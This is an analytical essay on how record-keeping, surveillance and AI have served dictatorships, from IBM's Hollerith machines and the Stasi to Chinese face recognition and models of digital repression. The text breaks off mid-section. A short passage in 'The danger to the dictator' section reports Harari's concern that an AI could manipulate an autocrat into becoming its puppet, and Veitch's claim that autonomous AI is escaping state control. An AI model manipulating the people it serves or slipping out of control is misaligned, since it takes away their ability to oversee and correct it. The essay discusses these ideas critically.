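The journalist Edwin Black made the strongest claims about IBM's punched-card machines in a 2001 book. In *IBM and the Holocaust*, an article marking the book's twentieth anniversary, Black (2021) argues that IBM's systems first found Germany's Jews through the census. Officials then matched the results with employment and financial records to impoverish the Jews, and used the location data to move them into ghettos. Black adds that punched cards scheduled the trains and that almost every concentration camp had a Hollerith department. The machines could not run without a steady supply of IBM's cards. In Black's view, the Nazis would still have shot hundreds of thousands of Jews to death without IBM, but they would not have murdered six million.

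In *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, the historian Saul Friedländer (2001) agreed that the Nazis used Hollerith machines to identify Jews by ancestry in Germany and the territories it annexed, and that the resulting lists were probably the basis for deportations from there. Two German historians, Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth, had documented this in 1984. But in most of Poland, the Baltic countries and the occupied parts of Russia, the Germans did not need sorted lists, because Jews came when the Germans ordered them to report to a certain place at a certain time.

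In Warsaw, the occupiers took a census of the Jewish population on 28 October 1939 and had results within two days, probably because they used Hollerith machines. Friedländer thinks the figures helped them restrict food and organise forced labour. When the deportations began in July 1942, however, the police did not need an alphabetical list to drive about 6,000 people a day to the assembly square.

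This is a serious problem for Black's estimate. About three million of the victims were Polish Jews, and more than a million others lived in the Soviet Union. If the killers mostly worked without lists in those countries, millions would still have died without IBM. The machines probably made persecution faster and more complete in places like Germany, where Jews lived scattered among a much larger population.

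Critics also doubt how much IBM's New York head office controlled during the war. Friedländer notes that a central part of Black's argument about the company's Geneva office rests on two newspaper articles. *Hitler and IBM*, a review in American Heritage, concluded that Black's evidence "never quite adds up" and noted that Holocaust survivors had dropped a lawsuit against the company. It also said that the machines were so scarce that the SS Race and Settlement Office had none until 1943. Black replied in American Heritage's *Holocaust Revisionism?* (2024), rejecting that example and accusing the reviewer of inventing history. Friedländer does agree with Black that IBM's chief, Thomas Watson, kept pursuing profit in Germany after it was clear that his machines were helping the regime register its victims.

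### The Dutch registry

The Netherlands is the strongest example for the view that good records made the Holocaust deadlier. Dutch towns kept a card for every resident, and the cards recorded religion. In January 1941 the German occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Jacobus Lentz, the official in charge of the population registers, designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. Amsterdam's civil servants drew a map of the city on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The Germans and their helpers killed about 102,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, or nearly three-quarters, compared with about a quarter of the Jews in France.

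France had no comparable register, and its census had not asked about religion since 1872. Black credits much of the lower death rate to René Carmille, who ran the French punched-card service and never delivered the lists of Jews. Friedländer objects that France deported foreign Jews at a far higher rate than French ones. If a lack of lists had been the main protection, it should have protected both groups. The Vichy government's greater willingness to hand over foreigners explains the difference better.

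The French police also managed without a national register. In October 1940 they ordered Jews in the Paris region to report to police stations, and clerks wrote out a card index of about 150,000 people by hand. Officers used it in July 1942 to arrest some 13,000 Jews in two days.

The German occupation also differed between the two countries. Committed Nazis ran the civilian administration of the Netherlands, while the army controlled northern France and the south had no German occupation until November 1942. The sociologist Marnix Croes found that Jewish survival rates varied widely even among Dutch towns, although every town had the same kind of register. The zeal of the local German security police seems to have been one of the reasons.

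The registry still made it much harder to disappear. Members of the Dutch resistance risked their lives to burn Amsterdam's copy in March 1943, but they destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and by then the deportation trains had been running for eight months. A democratic government had collected most of the information for ordinary administration, without knowing who would later control it.

### The Gestapo's volunteers

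Registers could show where people lived, but the Gestapo, the Nazis' secret political police, relied on the public to learn what people said at home. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), the historian Robert Gellately showed that the force was much smaller than its reputation suggested. Its Düsseldorf office had 281 officers for a region of about four million people.

Gellately examined the surviving Gestapo files from the area around Würzburg, including 175 cases in which the police suspected someone of forbidden contact with Jews. Tips from the public started 57% of these cases, and hardly any began with the Gestapo's own observations. Many informants had private motives, such as a quarrel with a neighbour or a wish to be rid of a husband. Some of the accusations were false, and officers complained about the time they wasted on them.

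Eric Johnson, who studied the Krefeld files for *Nazi Terror* (1999), thought this account made the Gestapo look too passive. He found that the Gestapo hunted Communists and Jews on its own initiative and often let other Germans off lightly. Both accounts may be right about different victims. The Gestapo could concentrate its few officers on the regime's main enemies partly because so many citizens watched each other without pay. Adena and colleagues found that radio propaganda increased the number of such citizens.

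### The Stasi

In communist East Germany, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, chose its own informers and usually turned away volunteers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts the Stasi at around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. By these figures, about one East German in 120 was an informer, and about one in 75 was either an employee or an informer.

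Other estimates vary. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites the journalist John Koehler's figure of one spy for every 66 citizens. Koehler also suggested one in 6.5, but only by adding a guess about occasional informants. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk has argued that the usual totals include people who did no real spying, and that there were about 109,000 informers. Even his figure implies a far denser network than the Gestapo's.

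Stasi informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The Stasi often used this information covertly. It might spread a distorted story with enough truth in it to ruin someone's reputation, or arrange for a critic's daughter to be denied a university place.

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the lasting damage from Stasi surveillance. Informers made up between 0.12% and 1.03% of a county's population, but the Stasi may have placed more of them in counties that were already unusual, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to spy, while nearly all other policy came from Berlin, so people on the two sides lived under much the same rules but different levels of surveillance. To remove the influence of local conditions, they also predicted each county's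 informer density from the average in the rest of its district. They then used surveys that followed the same people for up to 20 years after 1990.

An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, or about 0.14 per 100 people, reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and the chance that someone intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 points. Political interest was lower from the start, and the income gap appeared by the mid-1990s. The final version, which Lichter and colleagues published in 2021, also reports lasting losses of trust and income.

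These results depend heavily on the border comparison. Across all counties, people in more heavily spied-on places trusted strangers slightly more. The researchers think the Stasi sent more informers to places with more trust and better economic prospects, which would hide the harm in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the estimates would be more certain if the simple comparison also showed harm.

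### Why the Stasi did not save the regime

The Stasi knew the organised opposition very well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members, and its informers led two of the new parties formed that year. But most of the roughly 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October had never belonged to an opposition group.

The economist Timur Kuran explained such surprises by arguing that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, and that many will protest only if enough others already are. The Stasi could record that a nurse in Leipzig paid her union dues and hung out a flag on May Day, but not what she would do once 70,000 people were in the street, because she might not have known herself. Hungary had also opened its border with Austria in September, and the tens of thousands of East Germans leaving through it made the discontent obvious to everyone.

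Even with perfect information, the East German authorities would still have had to decide whether to shoot protesters. In June 1953, the young Stasi failed to foresee a national uprising, yet the regime survived because Soviet tanks crushed the protests. By 1989, East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, but Moscow had no intention of sending in its troops. The authorities gathered thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen in Leipzig, but local leaders held them back.

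Informers also could not stop people from leaving. About 2.7 million East Germans, roughly a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, until the government built the Berlin Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot those who tried to cross.

The Stasi may still have prolonged the dictatorship by keeping the opposition small for decades. East Germany's history alone can't show whether it did, because the Stasi, the Wall and the Soviet garrison were all there at the same time.

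### What the tools changed

Stalin's police carried out mass terror with very little information. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership gave each region quotas for arrests and executions. The execution quotas totalled about 76,000, and many regional officials asked for higher quotas. The police executed some 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. They had typewriters and card files but no reliable way of telling who opposed the regime, so they filled the quotas with former priests, better-off peasants, people with foreign names and anyone a prisoner had named under torture.

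Better information might have made this terror more selective. Frantz and colleagues point out that indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash that strengthens the opposition, and they think digital surveillance lets a regime avoid that backlash. More selective terror would harm fewer bystanders, but it might also be easier to sustain.

The Bolsheviks seized power in a coup and won a civil war, the Soviet army installed the East German communists, and Hitler took office through a bargain with conservatives. Information technology did not put any of these rulers in power, but it then reduced the labor needed for control, because one broadcast could reach millions of people and one sorting machine could replace a roomful of clerks. In Germany and the Netherlands, it also helped officials find people who might otherwise have escaped.

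All of it still required many willing people, including registrars, card punchers, policemen and neighbours with a grudge. Frantz and colleagues believe that a regime can now buy surveillance equipment and train a small group of officials to use it. If they are right, a ruler would depend on fewer people like Carmille, who could withhold his lists because someone had to run the machines.

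## Whether AI gives centralised rule an advantage

East Germany's leaders could not tell from the Stasi's files what 70,000 people in Leipzig were about to do. Some writers think AI could remove this weakness and even let centralised governments outperform democracies. The best-known version is Harari's article in *The Atlantic*, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place.

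In the twentieth century, centralised governments could not process all their information fast enough to make good decisions, which Harari gave as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. He thought machine learning might turn dictators' main handicap, their wish to bring everything together in one place, into a decisive advantage, because algorithms improve with more data. A government that ignored privacy and pooled its records on a billion people would get much better algorithms than a society that held only partial records on a million.

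### More data and better data

Treating governments as data processors leaves out what the rulers want. A dictator could know exactly how many people were hungry and still export grain. Elections also let voters dismiss a government, as well as tell it what they think. A dictatorship could therefore process information better than its rivals and still treat its people worse than they do.

The Soviet comparison is only partly right. Planners in Moscow had more to calculate than they could manage, but they also received false reports, which faster computing by itself would not have corrected. Officials in Soviet Uzbekistan spent years claiming payment for cotton that nobody had grown. In China, during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on their figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

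Pooling data helps much less when the data are false. Suppose 40% of a country's people oppose the leader but half of those opponents hide it. An analysis of a billion people's messages would put opposition at 20%, and the huge sample would make the figure look very precise. A poll of 1,000 people who felt free to answer honestly would give about 40%, with a margin of error of three points.

Harari's own example was medical research, where a government that ordered everyone to have their DNA sequenced would gain an immense advantage. That may be true of DNA, which people cannot falsify out of fear of the police. But democracies can pool health data too, as Denmark does in its national registers. The companies with the most capable AI models are mostly American, and they trained those models largely on text from the public internet, not on a state's files about its citizens. Harari's argument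 that dictators have an advantage in data therefore looks weaker than it did in 2018.

### What rulers cannot find out

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace answered Harari in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that authoritarian governments have trouble getting good information for political reasons that machine learning does not remove. Citizens who might go to prison for complaining keep quiet, and officials whose careers depend on good results report them even when the real results are bad.

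After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases. When covid appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use it. They punished a doctor who had warned colleagues, and they kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings were over. *Juking the Stats*, a study of official data in China, explains that such regimes invite manipulation because leaders use statistics as an easy way to monitor their subordinates, who know they are being monitored this way.

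Farrell and his co-authors also feared that AI would make some errors harder to notice. If police train a program on arrest records, it will flag the groups they already arrest most, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. This happens in democracies as well, but there the people affected can protest, sue or talk to a journalist. In a dictatorship, the leader may take the program's results as evidence when they reflect his own prejudices.

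Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. Yang's summary of the results, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, is that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially in political crises. A program learns to recognise forbidden opinions from examples, but frightened people supply few of them, and in a crisis they suddenly write things that were not among its examples.

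Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese state could not censor them, improved it significantly. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) therefore describes data as flowing in both directions. Dictatorships use data from democracies to improve their tools of repression, and censorship in dictatorships affects AI that companies build in democracies.

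Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is more sceptical about foreign data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he points out that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms. But one of his examples shows how quickly the censors can catch up. In September 2025, a live microphone recorded Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. Chinese users' jokes about it spread briefly before the censors suppressed the topic, even in private messages on WeChat.

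Yang's experiment also tested only a classifier trained for censorship. Today's language models are trained on a much wider range of text, and a censor can simply instruct one to remove jokes about the leader's age, without collecting thousands of examples. That makes the shortage of examples less serious than it was in 2023. Censorship also sometimes interferes with these models. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese political communication, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted her whole conversation about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up. But the deletion happened in the application around the model, and a security ministry could presumably use the model without that application.

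Better models help much less with opinions that people never express. Rulers have older ways of learning these opinions, including secret opinion polls and petition offices. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how the Chinese government leaves part of the internet open to gather information but stops people from using it to organise. Machines can also replace some of the officials who lie. Margaret Roberts, Yang's co-author, told Truex that a government relying on a machine depends less on people whose interests differ from its own. For example, a satellite can estimate a harvest without relying on the county secretary's report. But people still look after the instruments and can tamper with them. In 2017 a Chinese court jailed officials in Xi'an who had blocked air-quality sensors with cotton yarn.

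A dictator may also ignore good information, or appoint people who will not pass it on. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models how this gets worse over time. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but means he would suffer more if he later lost power. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty than their competence, and incompetent subordinates make serious mistakes more likely. An AI adviser could be competent and have no ambitions of its own, but the dictator would still have to accept bad news from it, and it would still depend on reports from his frightened officials.

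It is uncertain how much any of this threatens a dictatorship, because poor information leads to bad policy more reliably than to a regime's collapse. Another reader of Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without knowing very precisely what people thought. The reader attributed the party's survival to a loyal elite and close ties between party and army, both products of the revolution.

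### The calibration dilemma

Even with honest data, a ruler who uses predictive software to find opponents faces what Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". The software gives each person a suspicion score, and somebody must choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police will catch most real opponents but also punish many innocent people, some of whom will turn against the regime. Raising it spares more innocent people but misses more opponents.

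The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose a region has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. A test that catches 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 900 organisers, but it would also flag about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people on the police's list would be organisers. With a stricter threshold, the test might catch 50% of organisers and wrongly flag only 0.01% of everyone else. The police would then find 500 organisers and accuse about 1,000 innocent people, and the other 500 organisers would remain free.

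These figures apply to a search through a whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much more reliable when the state already has a suspect and wants to check whether a man on a station platform is that suspect. The dilemma is far milder for a regime that mainly wants to follow a few thousand known dissidents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see signs of the problem in Chinese regulation. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of those systems with the internet regulator and update the details when the systems change. They take this as evidence of a continual struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The evidence is rather indirect, because recommending videos is a different task from compiling a police watch list.

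### The end of zero covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that governments will tighten control until people resist, loosen it abruptly and then tighten it again. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's "zero covid" policy, which used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stop every outbreak. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or leave home. Some people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

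In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province who could not withdraw their savings planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. More than 1,300 of them reported that their Covid health codes had suspiciously turned red, and some could not leave the railway station. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials. That October, a protester on a Beijing bridge hung banners that called Xi Jinping a dictator.

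In November, a fire in an apartment block in the western city of Urumqi killed at least 10 people. TIME reported that many Chinese blamed pandemic controls for keeping residents locked in their homes, which officials denied. Crowds gathered in several cities, and some called for Xi to step down. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for a censor to find and gave the White Paper protests their name.

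On 7 December the government told officials to stop imposing widespread lockdowns and to let people quarantine at home. By then the police had begun tracking down protesters. According to *China*, an account by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, the police searched phones for banned apps such as Telegram and made people delete photographs of the protests.

This is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest, although it looks like whiplash. The officials in Henan changed the codes deliberately, so a more accurate system would not have protected the depositors. Lockdowns often confined everyone in a building or district, regardless of what any program predicted about each person. The health code system was also meant to identify people who might carry a virus rather than people who might protest.

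The protests and the retreat also have other explanations. ChinaFile names inconsistent signals from Beijing after the October party congress as the most immediate cause of the protests, and local corruption and mismanagement as background causes. The economy was suffering, and the Omicron variant spread too easily for lockdowns to contain it without doing too much harm. Some cities had begun relaxing their rules before the national announcement. Shanghai, for example, had stopped requiring a negative test for public transport by 5 December, according to The Strategist's *China's zero-Covid mess*.

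The episode does show that one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems did not stop people from protesting in many cities at once. Pan argues that people protested because lockdowns had made daily life worse for much of the population. She doubts there would be a similar backlash if only a small minority suffered from the system's mistakes while most people noticed less street crime. The party also stayed in power and found many of the protesters afterwards.

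### Checking the suspects

A ruler does not have to punish everyone the software flags, because officers can check the names first. In the illustration, the looser test produces a list of about 101,000 names. If each name took an officer a full day to check, about 450 officers could get through the list in a year. A force the size of the Stasi could have managed that quite easily. Repeating the search every month for new threats would take more than 5,000 officers, which is expensive but possible.

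AI could now do much of this checking. Suppose a second program examines each person on the list, and confirms 90% of the organisers but also wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent people. The police would then accuse about 1,000 innocent people, roughly as many as with the strict test, but they would catch 810 organisers instead of 500. The second program would need information that the first one lacked, such as the content of someone's messages instead of a list of their contacts. Otherwise it may only repeat the first one's mistakes.

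Harari's 2018 essay describes an error that such a check could catch. In 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. A current language model would probably translate the phrase correctly, and it could compare the post with everything else he had written before anyone arrested him.

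People still did most of this work in the systems Law describes. Programs made the first selection, and human reviewers decided the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents on surveillance technology that China exports also show analysts reviewing alerts and adjusting the system's sensitivity. Law expects human oversight to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks doubtful now that AI agents can read a long file, look up missing information and write a report, though a government might still want an official to approve each arrest.

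Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can only move the trade-off, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials and vendors distort the data. They are right that some trade-off will always remain, but they go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The number of innocent people on the list depends on the error rate, which better software can reduce. It matters a great deal politically whether a government wrongly accuses 100,000 people or 1,000. Roberts similarly says that greater accuracy might reduce the backlash and so strengthen surveillance.

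People who leave no evidence are harder to identify. An organiser who talks to friends on a walk, with her phone at home, may look like an innocent person in every database. Others may decide to protest only when they see a crowd, as in Leipzig in 1989. Even a thorough check of the available records cannot identify any of them in advance.

### Rulers who accept mistakes

Some rulers may not mind punishing the innocent. Pan argues that Chinese officials will tolerate many false accusations to avoid missing one real threat, and have accepted even mass internment as a consequence. Stalin carried out mass executions and stayed in power. For such a ruler, the looser test is better because it catches more organisers.

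Repression on that scale can still create opponents. In the interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos warned that people the state wrongly labels as threats may become threats as a result. In the illustration, if 1% of the 100,000 innocent people on the list started organising, they would add about 1,000 organisers, more than the 900 the test had found. But the government could imprison them, frighten their families or pick its targets from a minority that other citizens dislike. How many would fight back depends on the circumstances, so a general theory can't predict it.

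In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who did not cover their hair, but the cameras did not keep people at home. The regime had enough armed men willing to shoot protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### Fear without accuracy

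Surveillance can also work by making people afraid, even if it often fails to identify opponents. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could watch any prisoner at any time. Since the prisoners could not tell when he was watching them, they would have to behave as if he were always looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments exploit AI's reputation in the same way, which they call the "panopticon bluff".

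The bluff can work even if the system behind it is not very accurate. Under the looser test in the illustration, someone who stays out of politics has a 1% chance of being listed, while an organiser has a 90% chance. More than 99% of the people the test flags are not organisers, but anyone thinking of organising still has strong reason to fear it.

Fear makes a ruler's information worse, because people who are afraid hide their opinions. Fear can also fade. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to lose respect for a system after they see it make obvious mistakes or learn that a mask can defeat it. That is plausible, though people who no longer believe that the cameras see everything may still be afraid of the police.

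Of the three replies to the calibration dilemma, today's models have most strengthened the first, easier checking, because they can read and compare records that once needed an officer's attention. They have also made the bluff more convincing, since people know from using these systems how much they can understand. They have done little to change a ruler's willingness to hurt innocent people, although a ruler who worries about backlash now has a better way to avoid it. The next generation of models could make checking easier still. Harari's original argument requires AI to make dictatorships better at governing, and none of this does, because finding dissidents is a much narrower task than running an economy.

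### The danger to the dictator

In 2018 Harari thought AI would "probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He was less confident in his 2024 book *Nexus*. In an interview about the book (Spotmedia, *AI is not all good news for dictators*), he repeated that replacing officials with AI might make Soviet-style centralised systems superior. But he added that autocrats have usually had the most to fear from their own subordinates, and that an autocrat who gave AI too much power might become its puppet.

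Harari considers dictatorships far more vulnerable to such a takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a highly centralised state, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". A dictator also has fewer ways to discipline software than to discipline a general, since bots are immune to fear and punishment, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*. The legal scholar Scott Veitch, however, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI is escaping the control of every kind of state, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as others.

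A dictator could become a puppet even if AI cannot take power from people. If he learns about his country mainly through one AI system, whoever can alter that system can decide what he believes. That could be an ambitious security chief, the company that maintains the software or a foreign intelligence service. A president in a democracy who receives false reports can at least compare them with independent newspapers.

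## What studies of digital repression have found

Digital technology helps a dictator's opponents as well as the dictator. Police can follow an organiser through her phone, but she can also use it to call a demonstration within an hour. We therefore can't tell who gains overall just from what new tools allow governments to do. Political scientists and economists have studied this question using mathematical models and data on China and other dictatorships. They have found fairly good evidence that digital repression reduces protest, but much weaker evidence that it keeps dictatorships in power.

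### When repression and protest both get cheaper

Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled preventive repression, which means stopping opponents from organising instead of attacking protests already under way. A government chooses how much effort, r, to put into prevention, such as censorship and monitoring activists. An opposition group chooses how much effort, p, to put into organising. The government stops the group before it can mobilise anyone with probability S(r), which rises with r. If prevention fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(p), which rises with p. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)]G(p).

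Effort is a burden on both sides, and each extra unit is more of a burden than the last. Better technology reduces this burden for both. Neither side can see exactly what the other is doing, so each acts on what it expects the other to do.

In Dragu and Lupu's model, a government that expects more organising does more to prevent it, while a group that expects more repression organises less because it would probably fail. Better technology gives the government two reasons to repress more, because repression becomes easier and opponents with better tools are more dangerous. Its effect on the opposition is mixed, since organising becomes easier but the police are more active. Under these assumptions, Dragu and Lupu prove that successful prevention always becomes more likely as technology advances. The regime doesn't always become more likely to survive, because a group that gets past the police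 may be stronger than it would have been before.

A simple version of the model shows the difference. Let S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and let the costs be k·r²/2 for the government and k·p²/2 for the opposition, where a lower k means better technology. The government increases its effort, r, until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens when k·r = p. The opposition increases its effort, p, until k·p = 1 − r. Together, these equations give r = 1/(k² + 1) and p = k/(k² + 1). Dragu and Lupu work through the same version, with 1/t in place of k. The values of k below are only illustrative.

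| Cost level (k) | Government prevents organising | Group succeeds if prevention fails | Regime falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

As technology improves and k falls from 4 to 2, the police stop more than three times as many groups, but the regime is in more danger. The danger peaks when k is about 1.7, and below that, every further improvement in technology makes the regime safer. A study that finds surveillance prevents protest movements therefore hasn't shown that it prolongs dictatorships.

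The outcome also depends on who gets the technology. Dragu and Lupu give the example of face recognition, which helps governments but may be of little use to their opponents. If only the government's costs fell from 4 to 2 to 1, its chance of falling would drop from 22% to 20% to 16%. If only the opposition's costs fell to 1, that chance would rise to 64%, even though the government would respond with more repression. Dragu and Lupu infer that a dictator who can admit some technologies and block others, as the Chinese and Russian governments often can, is safer than one who has to accept them all.

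The model leaves out several things that might change this. In it, the government knows whom to repress, so it doesn't face the calibration dilemma. It also faces no threat from ambitious generals, and repression never makes anyone angrier. *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, presents a newer model in which the government lacks information and has to decide whether to repress. Surveillance can create a climate of fear in this model too, but it can also increase dissent when citizens have access to public information, because it gives them an opportunity to coordinate.

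Egypt seems to fit the theory. Dragu and Lupu point out in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* that Hosni Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance and censorship when protesters used social media to organise against it in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government has monitored the internet far more thoroughly, and Egypt has had no comparable movement since. They say only that preventive repression may be part of the reason. Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of demonstrators in August 2013, which would have deterred many people even without digital surveillance.

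### Face recognition in China

The most detailed evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police buy face recognition in response to unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and whether the sales help the companies that make it.

They collected almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms. About 28,000 of the contracts were with police forces and other security agencies. One, from a city in Heilongjiang province, called for a system that would cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. It recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

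When unrest in a Chinese prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. But something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather, because a thunderstorm may keep people off the streets but has no other obvious effect on whether the police buy software. On days when there was unrest somewhere in China, the local weather helped predict whether a particular prefecture would have some too.

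When Beraja and colleagues used only the unrest predicted in this way, they got a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. Their procedure divides the data at random, so the estimate varies with the division, and the median estimate from 100 divisions was 0.24. We can be more confident that unrest leads to purchases than about the size of the effect.

Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused unrest. The researchers instead looked at weather that usually favours unrest, and found that it had less effect in places where the police had already bought a lot of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half for AI and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras alone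 made no detectable difference.

Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the police's purchases merely reflected richer or better-run local governments. But unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, and a police force that bought AI may also have recruited more informers or trained its officers better. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders. None explained the result, but they could not check every other step the police might have taken to prevent unrest.

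Police forces also hired fewer people after buying the software, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, but somebody still had to act on what the software found. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes the sociologist Han Zhang's theory that information doesn't stop a protest unless local police or neighbourhood workers respond to it, and that governments have historically had trouble telling whether these people were patrolling and reporting.

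In the last part of the study, Beraja and colleagues looked at the companies. They call a contract politically motivated if a security agency signed it after a quarter of above-median unrest in the prefecture. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Roughly half of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract was with another kind of public agency.

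In this industry, repression seems to have funded innovation, and the resulting products could then help with further repression. This counts against the view of many economists that dictatorships are bad at innovation, partly because a ruler can seize whatever an inventor builds. But most of the products were probably modest improvements, and the study can't show whether demand from the police drew engineers away from other fields.

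Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI contributes to the Chinese state's ability to coerce people, not that it is the main source of the country's political stability. Their measure of unrest includes many local grievances that never threatened the Communist Party. Their data also end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests spread through cities full of cameras. Software that makes a strike over unpaid wages less likely may do little to prevent protests when people in a dozen cities are angry about the same thing.

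### Targeted arrests and public spending

Better surveillance may also harm people who never think of protesting. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, considers a ruler who faces two kinds of opponent. Radicals strongly oppose the regime and are the most likely to organise a protest. Moderates are less hostile, and public benefits can persuade them to stay at home. A ruler who can't tell them apart may spend on welfare and public services for everybody, which leaves the radicals without enough support to protest. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them becomes cheaper, and the ruler can spend less on everybody else.

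Xu tested this theory with China's Golden Shield Project, a national police system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance and later added street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in arrests and spending in counties that had completed it with changes over the same period in counties that had not.

After a county completed the system, its government arrested more political activists and spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. Some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the system, so the arrests are better evidence for the theory. Counties did not get the system in random order, although Xu reports that the results held after accounting for earlier levels of repression and other differences between counties.

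If Xu is right, when the police get better at finding activists, even a farmer they have never heard of can lose an irrigation project. The regime would save money on control, but worse public services would give moderates more to complain about, so the regime wouldn't necessarily be safer in the long run.

The effect on behaviour may not last either. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday life because they watch themselves and one another. Chen and Zhan expect this effect to weaken as people get used to surveillance and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. A study that measured obedience only in the first year or two after a city installed its cameras might therefore overestimate their lasting effect.

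### Dictatorships around the world

Results from China might not apply to poorer dictatorships with weaker police. Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships across the world from 2001 to 2017. They used experts' ratings of six practices:

- monitoring social media
- censoring social media
- shutting down social media
- filtering the internet
- shutting down the internet
- replacing social media with platforms that the state controls

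They combined the ratings into an index, then examined what happened when a dictatorship's score changed.

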